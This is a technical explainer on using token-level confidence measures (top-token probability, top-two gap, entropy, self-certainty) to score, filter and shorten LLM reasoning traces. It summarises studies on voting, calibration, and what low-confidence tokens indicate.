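# Top-token probability as a confidence signal for reasoning traces, and its use in shortening chains of thought

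## How a model assigns probabilities while it writes out its reasoning

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The largest of these, the top-token probability, is a measure of the model's confidence in the next token, and recording it takes very little extra computation because the model already calculates it. Researchers apply this number, and related measures such as its lead over the second-highest probability, to the long reasoning that newer models write before they answer a hard question. Some methods discard entire low-confidence attempts. Others delete sentences, stop the model once its answer appears settled, or train a model on the shortened text so that it writes less.

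This work examines what token probabilities reveal about a piece of written reasoning and whether they show which parts can be cut. Both questions are easy to muddle because a predictable token, a stable line of reasoning and a correct answer are different things. A model can be almost certain of its next token in the middle of a wrong argument, and it can reach the same correct answer by a different route on each run.

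### From raw scores to probabilities

A model reads and writes text in small pieces called tokens. A token may be a short word, part of a longer word, a punctuation mark or a few digits, and a model has a fixed vocabulary of them, usually tens or hundreds of thousands. Given the text so far, the network produces one raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, but only the differences between logits affect the probabilities.

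The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, so that everything comes out positive and adds up to 1. Most systems first divide the logits by a setting known as the temperature, T. For a token *i* with logit z_i, the full formula is:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose a model has just worked out that the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 is 21, and its vocabulary has only three tokens, "So", "Wait" and "The", with logits of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials of these logits are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by that total gives the probabilities in the middle column below.

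| Next token | Logit | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| So | 2 | 0.867 | 0.665 | 0.506 |
| Wait | 1 | 0.117 | 0.245 | 0.307 |
| The | 0 | 0.016 | 0.090 | 0.186 |

Lowering the temperature raises the top token's probability, and raising the temperature brings the probabilities closer together, but the tokens' ranking stays the same. The same model at the same position can therefore appear more or less confident depending on the temperature used to calculate the probabilities, and comparisons between studies have to account for this. At a temperature of 1, a token whose logit is one higher than another's is always about 2.7 times as likely, regardless of the other tokens' logits. Software usually reports the natural logarithm of the probability, or "logprob", which for "So" at a temperature of 1 is about −0.41.

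Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so here it writes "So" every time. Sampling picks a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so at a temperature of 1 it writes "Wait" in about one run out of four. The model then adds the chosen token to the text and computes new logits for the next position from everything written so far, so each choice affects every later probability. A run that continues with "Wait" will probably go on to check the arithmetic, while one that continues with "So" will probably state the answer.

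Small uncertainties also compound. The probability of an exact text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a passage of 1,000 tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, has about a one in 23,000 chance of being generated word for word. Most of the alternatives might differ only in phrasing, but token probabilities alone are not enough to determine whether they do. They are also not enough to determine whether 21 is right, since the 0.665 in the table is only the probability that the model writes "So" next.

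### Chains of thought and the models that write them

A chain of thought, or reasoning trace, is the full text a model writes while it works towards an answer. A step is a unit of that text, usually a sentence or a paragraph. Reasoning models are language models trained to produce such traces by default. *Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Barth and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the early systems, gives OpenAI's o1 and o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ as examples. It describes reasoning models as combining large language models with reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error that rewards success.

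Reasoning traces are long partly because a network does a roughly fixed amount of computation per token, so a problem that needs more computation needs more tokens. Writing out intermediate results also lets the model use them later. When the reward depends on the final answer, training tends to reinforce any habit that raises the share of right answers, including wordy habits, unless the developer also penalises length. Anthropic's *Thinking*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, describes the model restating the question, trying approaches, checking intermediate results and dropping paths that fail.

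The length of a reasoning trace varies with the problem. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* gives a range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, and recommends initially reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output. Both companies charge for reasoning tokens at the output rate, even though customers never see them. If a trace reaches the length limit, the customer may be charged without receiving a visible answer.

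Some of this length goes on reflection steps, in which the model rechecks or reconsiders earlier work. They often open with "Wait" or "Alternatively". Anthropic's documentation happens to use the divisor problem above as its example, and the summary of the model's working is four short lines:

- 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147
- 462 = 3 × 147 + 21
- 147 = 7 × 21 + 0
- so the greatest common divisor is 21

A more cautious trace might continue, "Wait, 1071 / 21 is 51 and 462 / 21 is 22, and 51 and 22 share no factor, so 21 holds up." This check is sound and nearly doubles the length of the working without changing the answer, but it would have caught a slip in the second line. This makes it hard to shorten traces by removing reflection steps. Rechecking correct work is unnecessary in hindsight, but the model has to choose whether to recheck before anyone has marked the answer.

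Sources differ on how much a model gains by checking its work and changing course. Anthropic counts both among the reasons that thinking helps on hard tasks. But Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *Deep Think with Confidence* that when a model's confidence drops sharply amid repeated words like "wait" and "think again", the reasoning loses its flow and errors follow. Both could be right. A model may recheck most when its reasoning is already going wrong, in which case the words would accompany errors without causing them.

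### Test problems, votes and scores

Most of the experiments in this field use problems with a short final answer that a program can mark. Four sets come up again and again:

- GSM8K holds about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic.
- MATH-500 is a selection of 500 problems from MATH, a larger collection drawn from American school mathematics competitions.
- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, has two papers a year of 15 hard questions each, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.
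- GPQA consists of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry; many studies use a 198-question subset, GPQA Diamond.

These sets are no longer hard for strong models. In the experiments of Fu and colleagues, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B answered 91.8% of the AIME 2025 questions correctly using a single trace for each. It therefore missed only two or three of the 30 questions on average, so a method that shortens traces without lowering accuracy on this test might still lower it on harder problems.

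Because sampling gives a different trace each time, one way to get a better answer is majority voting. The model writes many traces for the same question, and the method returns the answer *a* with the highest vote count V(a), which is the number of traces that end in *a*. If five traces end in 21, 21, 7, 21 and 3, the method returns 21. Voting works when the right answers agree and the mistakes differ, but if the model makes the same mistake most of the time, adding traces makes the method more likely to return that mistake.

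Majority voting can raise accuracy substantially, but it requires many more tokens. Fu and colleagues report that it raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, from 68% to 82% on AIME 2025, using 511 extra traces per question and 100 million extra tokens. If the total covers all 30 questions, the average trace was about 6,500 tokens long. The benefit also depends on the test. With 512 traces per question, the accuracy of the larger Qwen3-32B rose from 78.0% to 93.3% on BRUMO25, another mathematics competition, but only from 68.9% to 72.2% on GPQA Diamond. The multiple-choice format of GPQA Diamond may be part of the reason, since wrong traces agree more often when there are only a few possible answers.

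A plain vote counts careful and botched traces equally. If a system could tell them apart by their token probabilities, it could give the botched traces less weight, or stop writing them partway through to save tokens. Researchers often measure how well a score separates correct traces from incorrect ones by its AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct trace scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

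### Who can read the probabilities

Measuring confidence this way requires access to the model's token probabilities. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its trained parameters, can read every logit at every position in both the trace and the answer. Fu and colleagues used only open-weight models, five in total, from the DeepSeek, Qwen and GPT-OSS families.

The main commercial providers return much less, and what they do return has been shrinking. OpenAI does not provide log probabilities when reasoning is on. Its guide *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the log-probability settings from a request, along with temperature, unless the reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer that setting, so there is no supported way to get token probabilities from either. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer it, but with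 reasoning off they produce no hidden trace to measure. *Using GPT-5.4* had already warned that requesting log probabilities with reasoning on would produce an error. OpenAI also hides the raw reasoning tokens, and customers can get only a summary.

Anthropic withholds the raw chain of thought under every display setting. Customers can request a summary, which newer Claude models omit by default, but a different model writes it. Token probabilities for the summary would therefore describe that model's writing rather than the original reasoning. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which covers the layer that lets software built for OpenAI's models call Claude, lists the request settings for log probabilities as ignored and the response field as always empty. Through the same layer, Claude models from version 4.7 on reject any temperature below 1, so developers cannot approximate greedy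 decoding by lowering the temperature.

Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, announced that Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, would return log probabilities for the chosen token and its top alternatives. Later, in the Google forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer reported that previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had started to return an error on requests that had worked until that day. J_Kvt asked in another thread, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, whether this was a bug or a decision. The reply was that it was working as intended and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models". It is less clear whether the older Gemini 2.5 models still return them, because J_Kvt still got log probabilities from 2.5 Flash, while a user in the first thread had seen them stop on 2.5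 too.

Outsiders have to study token confidence in reasoning traces on open-weight models, and mostly only the companies can check whether the findings carry over to the leading closed models. Majority voting also works on closed models, because it needs only final answers. A customer can ask the same question twenty times and count how often each answer comes back. This gives a rough measure of the model's confidence, but costs twenty times as much as asking once.

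## Top-token probability, the top-two gap and related measures

At every position, a model produces tens of thousands of token probabilities, which a confidence measure reduces to one number. The common measures differ mainly in how many tokens' probabilities they use, and they can give different results for which of two positions is more certain.

### Measures for a single position

At each position, p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on are the token probabilities from largest to smallest, and z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on are the corresponding logits. The top-token probability is p₁. Many studies use its natural logarithm, log p₁, which ranks positions in the same order.

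The sampled token's probability differs from the top-token probability whenever sampling picks a token other than the most likely one. In the earlier example, if the model samples "Wait" instead of "So", the top-token probability at that position is still 0.665, but the sampled token's probability is 0.245.

The top-two gap is p₁ − p₂, or 0.420 in this example. The top-two logit gap is z₁ − z₂, which here is 2 − 1 = 1. Dividing the softmax formula for p₁ by the one for p₂ cancels the shared total and leaves:

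log(p₁ / p₂) = (z₁ − z₂) / T

At a temperature of 1, the logit gap therefore equals the log of the probability ratio. Other tokens affect the probability gap but not the logit gap. For example, two tokens at 0.90 and 0.09 have the same logit gap, 2.30, as two at 0.50 and 0.05, but their probability gaps are 0.81 and 0.45. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* that logit gaps also have a practical advantage. Changing the temperature divides them all by the same number, so positions ranked by logit gap keep their order. Positions ranked by probability gap or entropy can change order.

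van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, prefer the probability gap to the top-token probability because a fairly likely token may have a close rival. Their example is a top token at 0.6 and a runner-up at 0.55, which is impossible, since the two add up to more than 1. A top token at 0.6 leaves at most 0.4 for the runner-up, so the gap is at least 0.2, and with a top token at 0.95 it is at least 0.90. Their argument is a good one when p₁ is around a half or lower. Well above that, p₁ alone rules out a close race.

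Token entropy uses the whole distribution:

H = −Σ_j p_j log p_j

The entropy H is 0 when one token has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log V, when all V tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Raising *e* to the power H gives a rough count of the plausible tokens. For example, two equally likely tokens have an entropy of 0.69 nats and a count of 2.

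Top-k confidence is the per-token score in DeepConf, Fu and colleagues' method for filtering traces. It averages over the k likeliest tokens:

C = −(1/k) Σ log p_j, for j from 1 to k

A higher score means the model is more confident. As p₁ grows, the top token's own term shrinks, but the other tokens lose probability and their terms grow by more. The score is lowest, at log k, when the k tokens share all the probability equally, and it has no upper limit. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) converts it to a scale from 0 to 1 by dividing it by 8 and capping the result at 1. The default stopping threshold in the DeepConf code is 17, so the cap can erase differences that the original method might use.

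Self-certainty extends the same idea to the full vocabulary. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, define it at each position as the distance from a uniform distribution, in which every token has a probability of 1/V:

self-certainty = −(1/V) Σ_j log(V p_j)

Self-certainty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, from the uniform distribution to the model's token distribution. Swapping the two distributions gives log V − H, where V is the vocabulary size and H is the entropy. The swap makes a large difference because entropy weights each token by its probability, so very unlikely tokens barely affect it. Self-certainty gives every token equal weight, and the thousands of very unlikely ones account for nearly all of its value.

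Top-k confidence is the same as self-certainty computed over only the k most probable tokens, apart from a constant. Zhou and colleagues also call this top-k version "self-certainty", while Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues (2026) call it "Token-Confidence" in *TERMINATOR*. Both set k to 20, as does the DeepConf code.

### The same top token, different verdicts

Suppose distribution A gives three tokens probabilities of 0.50, 0.48 and 0.02. Distribution B gives one token 0.50, another 0.05, and ten more 0.045 each. The top two tokens in A are almost equally likely, while the top token in B is at least ten times as likely as any other.

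| Measure | A | B | More certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-token probability | 0.50 | 0.50 | tie |
| Top-two gap | 0.02 | 0.45 | B |
| Top-two logit gap (T = 1) | 0.04 | 2.30 | B |
| Token entropy, in nats | 0.78 | 1.89 | A |
| Top-k confidence, k = 3 | 1.78 | 2.26 | B |
| Top-k confidence, k = 12 | 10.8 | 2.9 | A |
| Self-certainty, 12-token vocabulary | 8.3 | 0.4 | A |

The last two rows assume that A has nine further tokens with a probability of one in a million each. These tokens hardly ever appear, but each adds 13.8 to the sum in top-k confidence, which is enough to reverse the result for k = 3. A study that reports top-k confidence without giving k therefore omits important information.

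Both rankings are valid because the gap and entropy measure different things. A tiny change in the logits could replace the top token in A but not in B, so the gap is the better measure of whether greedy decoding would choose the same token again. Entropy is better for estimating how many ways the text could continue, which is about 2.2 for A and 6.6 for B. If one token is sampled from the distribution, the most likely token has a one-half chance of being chosen in either case.

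The choice of measure also matters on real traces. Zhou and colleagues generated answers with five open models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond, then scored each trace with four measures, all averaged over the whole trace. Among traces for the same question, the average AUROC was 0.615 for both top-k confidence and a logit gap, but only 0.532 for entropy and 0.528 for the log of the top-token probability. With Qwen3-8B, the logit gap reached 0.674, while the log of the top-token probability scored 0.493, slightly worse than chance. These results suggest that the lower-ranked candidates carry information that the top token alone does not. They are not evidence for the top-two gap, because the logit gap in this study runs from the most likely token to the twentieth.

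### From token values to a trace score

A trace may have 10,000 token positions, and most methods need one score for the whole trace. One option is the probability of the exact text, which is the product of the sampled tokens' probabilities. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that a longer text gets a lower score even if it means the same as a shorter one.

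The usual remedy is to average the log-probabilities. Raising *e* to the power of that average gives the length-normalised probability, and its reciprocal is the perplexity, so all three rank traces identically. Averaging removes the automatic penalty for length but can introduce the opposite bias. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Kang and colleagues found that longer responses tended to score as more confident on every measure they plotted except self-certainty. Perplexity also favoured responses that never reached an answer. Many of these repeated themselves, and repeated text gets high probabilities because it is easy to predict.

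Averaging also hides short drops in confidence. Suppose two traces of 10,000 tokens have a top-token probability of 0.98 throughout, except for 20 consecutive tokens at 0.40 in the middle of one of them. Those 20 tokens could contain the decisive mistake, but they lower the mean by only 20 × 0.58 / 10,000, or about 0.001. The table compares the mean with other ways of combining the values, using sliding windows of 2,048 tokens, a size that Fu and colleagues often use.

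| Way of combining | Steady trace | Trace with a weak passage | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | 0.980 | 0.979 | Short lapses |
| Minimum over tokens | 0.980 | 0.400 | Everything except one token |
| Lowest window | 0.980 | 0.974 | Weak passages outside that window |
| Mean of the lowest tenth of windows | 0.980 | 0.974 | Often the same, because windows overlap |
| Final 2,048 tokens | 0.980 | 0.980 | Everything earlier |

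Only the minimum drops sharply, but it would drop just as far if the model had once split its probability between "so" and "thus". Windows are a compromise, and their length matters. A 100-token window around the weak passage would average 0.864, but averages over windows that short also vary more with ordinary choices of wording. The lowest tenth of windows covers less of the trace than it seems to. About 8,000 windows fit in this trace, and some 2,000 of them contain the whole weak passage, so the lowest 800 all come from the same place. A second, slightly less weak passage elsewhere would not affect the score.

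The differences between these rules can be small. When Fu and colleagues kept the highest-scoring tenth of traces before a vote, average accuracy ranged only from 83.9% with the mean to 84.6% with the final tenth of each trace. The best rule may also depend on the length of the text. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) found in preliminary tests that, for single factual claims, taking the highest token entropy worked noticeably better than averaging. A claim has few tokens, so there are fewer chances for a harmlessly uncertain token to set the score. Methods that delete parts of a trace instead combine entropies within each step.

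Zhou and colleagues found higher average confidence for digits, mathematical symbols and punctuation than for ordinary words, in all five models and on all four measures. A trace full of formulas can therefore score higher than one written mostly in prose, even if both are equally sound. The later pieces of a word also scored higher than its first piece, presumably because the start of a word limits how it can end. Leaving these later pieces out of the average did not reliably improve the ranking.

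### Calibration and ranking

Confidence scores are useful for different purposes depending on whether their values match real frequencies and whether correct answers score higher than incorrect ones. The match with frequencies is calibration. By the definition in *CALIBER* (2026), a score is calibrated if predictions with confidence p are correct with probability p. The usual summary of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts n predictions into bins by confidence:

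ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Here |B_m| is the number of predictions in bin m, acc(B_m) is the share that are correct, and conf(B_m) is their average confidence. Suppose 60 answers have a confidence of 0.9 and 48 of them are right, while 40 have a confidence of 0.6 and 24 are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.06.

Calibration only makes sense for scores on a probability scale, so a top-k confidence of 17 is neither calibrated nor miscalibrated. Such scores can still rank answers well, because ranking depends only on their order.

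A perfectly calibrated score can be useless for choosing between answers to the same question. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5%. A score of 0.95 for every answer to an easy question and 0.05 for every answer to a hard one is perfectly calibrated, but it cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones to the same question because they all get the same score.

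Their experiments on nine open models showed much the same split. Asking a model to rate its answer as 0 or 1 gave the lowest ECE, 0.005, but when one of two answers to a question was right, the right one got the higher rating only 52.2% of the time. The length-normalised probability of the trace had the highest ECE, 0.090, but it scored the right answer higher 59.0% of the time. The best ranking, at 62.3%, came from asking for the same 0-or-1 rating and using the probability of the token "1" as the score instead of the rating itself.

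*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports statistically indistinguishable ECEs of 0.036, 0.043 and 0.037 for three confidence signals. However, the consensus-based signal had more than twice the resolution of the model's stated confidence. Resolution measures how far accuracy at each confidence level departs from overall accuracy, so it is higher for a score that sorts answers well.

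An AUROC can mislead as well, depending on which answers it compares. Zhou and colleagues imagine two questions with ten answers each. All ten answers to the first question score 1, and nine are right. All ten answers to the second score 0, and one is right. Pooling the twenty answers gives an AUROC of 0.9, but within each question it is 0.5. In their data, the logit gap had a pooled AUROC of 0.799, against 0.583 for pairs of answers to the same question. On average, 99% of the pairs in the pooled figure came from different questions, so it mostly reflects which questions are easy for the model. That is useful for deciding where to use more computation, but much less useful for choosing among traces for one question.

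Even with a respectable AUROC, using a confidence score to filter out errors can discard many correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulated a well-calibrated score with an AUROC of 0.71, in line with the average in the literature. Using it to cut the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers.

### Why a likely token is not a likely truth

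A next-token probability describes text, and it differs from the probability that a statement is true partly because the same statement can be worded in many ways. If a model has finished its calculation and gives "So" a probability of 0.40, "Thus" 0.35 and "Hence" 0.20, the top-two gap is only 0.05, although all three words, which together have 95% of the probability, lead to the same conclusion.

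Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, showed that splitting probability among different wordings of the same answer can distort results on multiple-choice questions. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but when they replaced "USA" with the rarer "U.S. of A.", "Canada" had the higher probability. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that other wordings cannot change the winner if their total probability is smaller than the top-two gap. For example, if the top two choices have probabilities of 0.50 and 0.30 and other wordings total 0.10, the first choice still wins even if all of that 0.10 is added to the second, bringing it to 0.40.

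Fadeeva and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about the fact itself from uncertainty about wording and about which kind of claim comes next. Only uncertainty about the fact bears on truth, and their measure, claim-conditioned probability, is designed to isolate it. The measure is the total probability of the alternatives that mean the same as the chosen word, divided by the total probability of all alternatives that make the same kind of claim.

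Suppose that after "She studied" a model assigns probabilities of 0.40 to "in", 0.30 to "painting", 0.20 to "art" and 0.10 to "acting". The raw probability of "painting" is 0.30. Suppose also that "art" counts as the same claim as "painting", and that "in" is excluded because it would begin a date or place, which is a different kind of claim. The adjusted value is then (0.30 + 0.20) / (0.30 + 0.20 + 0.10), or 0.83. The adjusted value beat simpler measures at finding errors in generated biographies, but it needs a second model to judge which alternatives agree, so it takes more computation than the raw probability.

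*Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct became more accurate as the number of correct answers to a question rose, while most measures of its confidence fell.

A single slip can lead to the opposite error, high confidence in something false. Suppose a model working on the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 writes the first remainder as 157 instead of 147. The correct next line is now 462 = 2 × 157 + 148, followed by 157 = 1 × 148 + 9, and the method eventually gives 1 instead of 21. Token probabilities are conditional on the text so far, including the mistake, and each later line follows from the one before, so a model that is good at arithmetic can give nearly every token a high probability.

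Kang and colleagues give a real example in which a model makes a mistake in the first step of solving a quadratic equation, then calculates correctly from there. The later steps scored about as well on perplexity as similar steps in a correct solution, but worse on self-certainty. That would be an advantage of self-certainty if it were typical, but this is only one example.

Pressure from a user can have a similar effect. In the conversations studied in *Not One Belief* (2026), the likelihood of a model's answer initially separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.85. After a user pressed a claim on the model, the AUROC fell to 0.63, because the likelihood now followed whichever answer the model kept.

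A model's average confidence can be higher on a test where it gets nearly every question wrong than on one where it gets most right. Gani and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model had an average rescaled top-k confidence of 0.73 on HLE, a set of expert-level academic questions, but answered only 6% of them correctly. On LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, its average confidence was 0.67 and it answered 76% correctly. Differences in the text may explain some of this, since traces with more symbols and digits tend to score higher regardless of their quality.

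## What low-confidence tokens in a reasoning trace mark

A model's top-token probability can be low because several continuations would work, because the model does not know which one is right, or because it can word the same thing in several ways. Neither high nor low confidence establishes whether a statement is true. Li, Su and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sample Smart, Not Hard* that existing methods treat low confidence in conflicting ways. Some sample more widely wherever the model is unsure, on the assumption that several continuations are valid. Others, including DeepConf, discard low-confidence traces, on the assumption that the model is probably making a mistake.

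### Three explanations and how to test them

Suppose a trace for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 contains three low-gap positions, where the two likeliest tokens have nearly equal probability. In each case the top token has a probability of 0.50 and the runner-up 0.45. The probabilities look the same, but making the model write the runner-up would have different effects:

| Explanation | Top token and runner-up | Expected effect of taking the runner-up |
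|---|---|---|
| Wording | "So" or "Thus" | Same working, same answer |
| Valid choice | "divide" or "factor" | Different working, correct about as often |
| Lack of knowledge | "441" or "431" for 3 × 147 | Wrong answer more often |

Grading the final answers can therefore reveal a lack of knowledge, but distinguishing a choice between valid approaches from a choice of wording also requires comparing the text that follows. These explanations for low confidence can overlap. A model may have to choose between two methods without knowing which one works. That position is a fork, but the choice matters, and the second most likely token could be better than the top one.

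### Low confidence as a risk of error

Li and colleagues measured correctness against reference solutions. They fed each solution to a model one token at a time and recorded two things at every position: the top-token probability, and the rank the model gave to the token that actually came next in the solution. They then grouped the positions into bins by top-token probability. For bin m and rank r, the correctness c(m, r) is the share of positions in the bin where the reference token had that rank. If p(m, r) is the average probability of the token at that rank, the expected accuracy of sampling in the bin is:

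C(m) = Σ_r p(m, r) × c(m, r)

When a small Qwen2.5 model's top token had a probability above 0.8, that token matched the reference 90.7% of the time, and the second most likely token 3.9%. At every model size, expected accuracy was lower when confidence was lower, and it was poor in the lowest-confidence bin even for the largest models.

These figures are not enough to show which explanation is right. A token counts as correct only if it matches the reference exactly, so "Thus" is an error if the reference has "So". A well-calibrated model would also produce the same pattern whatever the cause, because a top token with a probability of 0.3 should match the reference about 30% of the time.

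Their experiments on generated text are more informative. In one, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct used greedy decoding on GSM8K but sampled from the whole vocabulary whenever its top-token probability fell in a chosen bin. Sampling in the lowest bin did not improve the majority vote and produced few new answers. The largest gains came from sampling at probabilities between 0.3 and 0.6. This counts against the idea that the least confident positions are useful forks, but the test may have included few such positions. The lowest bin contained 0% of positions in the GSM8K reference solutions, compared with 6.01% in a set of short stories, where a writer has many more acceptable ways to continue.

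Li and colleagues also tried a rule called Greedy-Threshold, which takes the top token whenever its probability is below 0.3 and samples normally otherwise. With 32 traces per question, it raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's majority-vote accuracy on GSM8K from 73.1% to 75.5%. It changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points for the 3-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions. With GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, the share of correct traces rose from 48.7% to 55.2% on AIME 2024 and from 56.1% to 59.9% on AIME 2025. Li and colleagues conclude that low-confidence positions in reasoning tasks are mostly places where errors start and grow, especially in smaller models.

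This is good evidence against sampling freely at such positions, but weaker evidence against choosing the second most likely token. When the top token has a probability of only 0.2, much of the rest may be spread over hundreds of unlikely tokens, and Greedy-Threshold excludes all of them, along with any token nearly as likely as the top one. A different rule in the same study bans only tokens with a probability below 0.05, at every position, so close alternatives can still be sampled. It raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 78.2% on GSM8K, more than Greedy-Threshold did, and nearly matched Greedy-Threshold on AIME 2024, at 54.9%. It had no effect on AIME 2025. Much of the harm from sampling may therefore come from very unlikely tokens.

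### Unlikely openings that still lead to correct answers

Even very unlikely tokens can do little harm at the start of a response. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, Kim and No (2026) studied the first word of the response, usually one like "First", "Let" or "To". (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program grades the model's answers during training.) They ranked the possible first tokens for each question, made the model start with the token at a given rank, and let it continue normally.

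| Model | Test | Top token's probability divided by the 20th token's | Correct with top token | Correct with 20th token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | BigMath-Easy | 1,100 | 43.1% | 37.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GSM8K | 51,000 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | GSM8K | 260,000 | 96.4% | 90.1% |
| Gemma4-31B, instruction-tuned | GSM8K | 3.1 million | 96.7% | 96.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | GSM8K | 14 million | 92.5% | 90.3% |

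Across nine pairings of a model with a test, the top token was roughly a thousand to ten million times as likely as the twentieth. Accuracy was lower with the twentieth token in all nine cases, but by at most 6.3 percentage points. These differences are small compared with the differences in probability, but they are not negligible. For Qwen3.6-27B, the error rate rose from 3.6% to 9.9%.

The choice of first token also affected the meaning of the rest of the response. Kim and No removed the first token from each response and measured how much the remaining texts differed in meaning. Responses that began with the twentieth-ranked token varied more than ordinary samples, and those that began with a random choice from the top 20 varied most. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a wider range of first tokens raised its average accuracy on four mathematics tests to 43.8%, compared with 37.6% for the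 same training method without this change.

The base version of Gemma4-31B, before instruction tuning, was an exception. Its probabilities were less concentrated, and its accuracy fell from 70.0% with the top opener to 55.3% with the twentieth. The tuned version put far more probability on one opener, but that preference was almost unrelated to accuracy, so at this position it seems to reflect habitual phrasing more than which openers lead to correct answers.

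These results conflict with those of Li and colleagues less directly than they seem to. The models were usually confident about the opener, so the experiment tests unlikely tokens rather than low-confidence positions. An opener also constrains little of what follows, whereas an unlikely digit in the middle of a multiplication is probably wrong, and every later line may depend on it.

### How confidence changes within a trace

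In *RelayGen*, Song, Kim and Kim (2026) measured the top-two gap along traces that Qwen3-32B wrote for AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond, and found that it varied substantially. They also looked at words that signal a turn in the reasoning, such as "wait", "but" and "therefore", and averaged the gap over the rest of the sentence after each one. The gap tended to be larger after "Thus", which often introduces a conclusion or summary. After "so", which means much the same, it was inconsistent and sometimes smaller. A list of connecting words is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the gap, especially since the pattern differs between models.

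RelayGen uses these measurements to save computation. When the large model writes a word that usually precedes high-gap text, a smaller model finishes the sentence. The smaller model also writes the final response after the reasoning ends. With Qwen3-1.7B as the smaller model, accuracy on AIME 2025 was 68.3%, compared with 70.0% for the large model alone and 31.7% for the small one. In a timing test, the small model wrote about 30% of the tokens. When Song and colleagues switched models after every candidate word, regardless of the gap, accuracy fell to 60.0%, though some of that drop may have occurred because the small model wrote more of the trace. The results fit the idea that high-gap passages are easier to write, but they don't show that the passages are unnecessary, because RelayGen still writes them.

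Words that signal doubt are more common in traces that end in a wrong answer. In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) averaged the probabilities that models gave to particular tokens right after a blank line, where a new paragraph starts.

| Token | R1-32B, correct traces | R1-32B, incorrect traces | QwQ-32B, correct traces | QwQ-32B, incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therefore | 4.1% | 1.6% | 7.6% | 3.6% |
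| Alternatively | 3.7% | 9.0% | 7.8% | 17.8% |
| The | 5.0% | 3.1% | 5.5% | 8.5% |

R1-32B, a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, gave "Wait" an average probability of 15.4% in correct traces and 25.8% in incorrect ones. The words that distinguished correct from incorrect traces were similar for R1 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, but differed between models with different training. For example, "The" was associated with correct traces in one of R1-32B and QwQ-32B, and with incorrect traces in the other.

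Here too, "Wait" may accompany errors without causing them. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the word marks an attempt to repair faulty reasoning. An average probability of 25.8% for "Wait" also doesn't show that the model had low confidence at each paragraph break. The top token could have had a probability near 100% at every break, with "Wait" as that token at about a quarter of them.

The role of a "Wait" also depends on when it appears. Hwang and colleagues cut traces short at successive points, asked the model for an answer, and found that the probability of the correct answer often jumped. When "Wait" appears before the jump, the model tends to extend or revise its reasoning, while after the jump it tends to recheck a decision it has already made.

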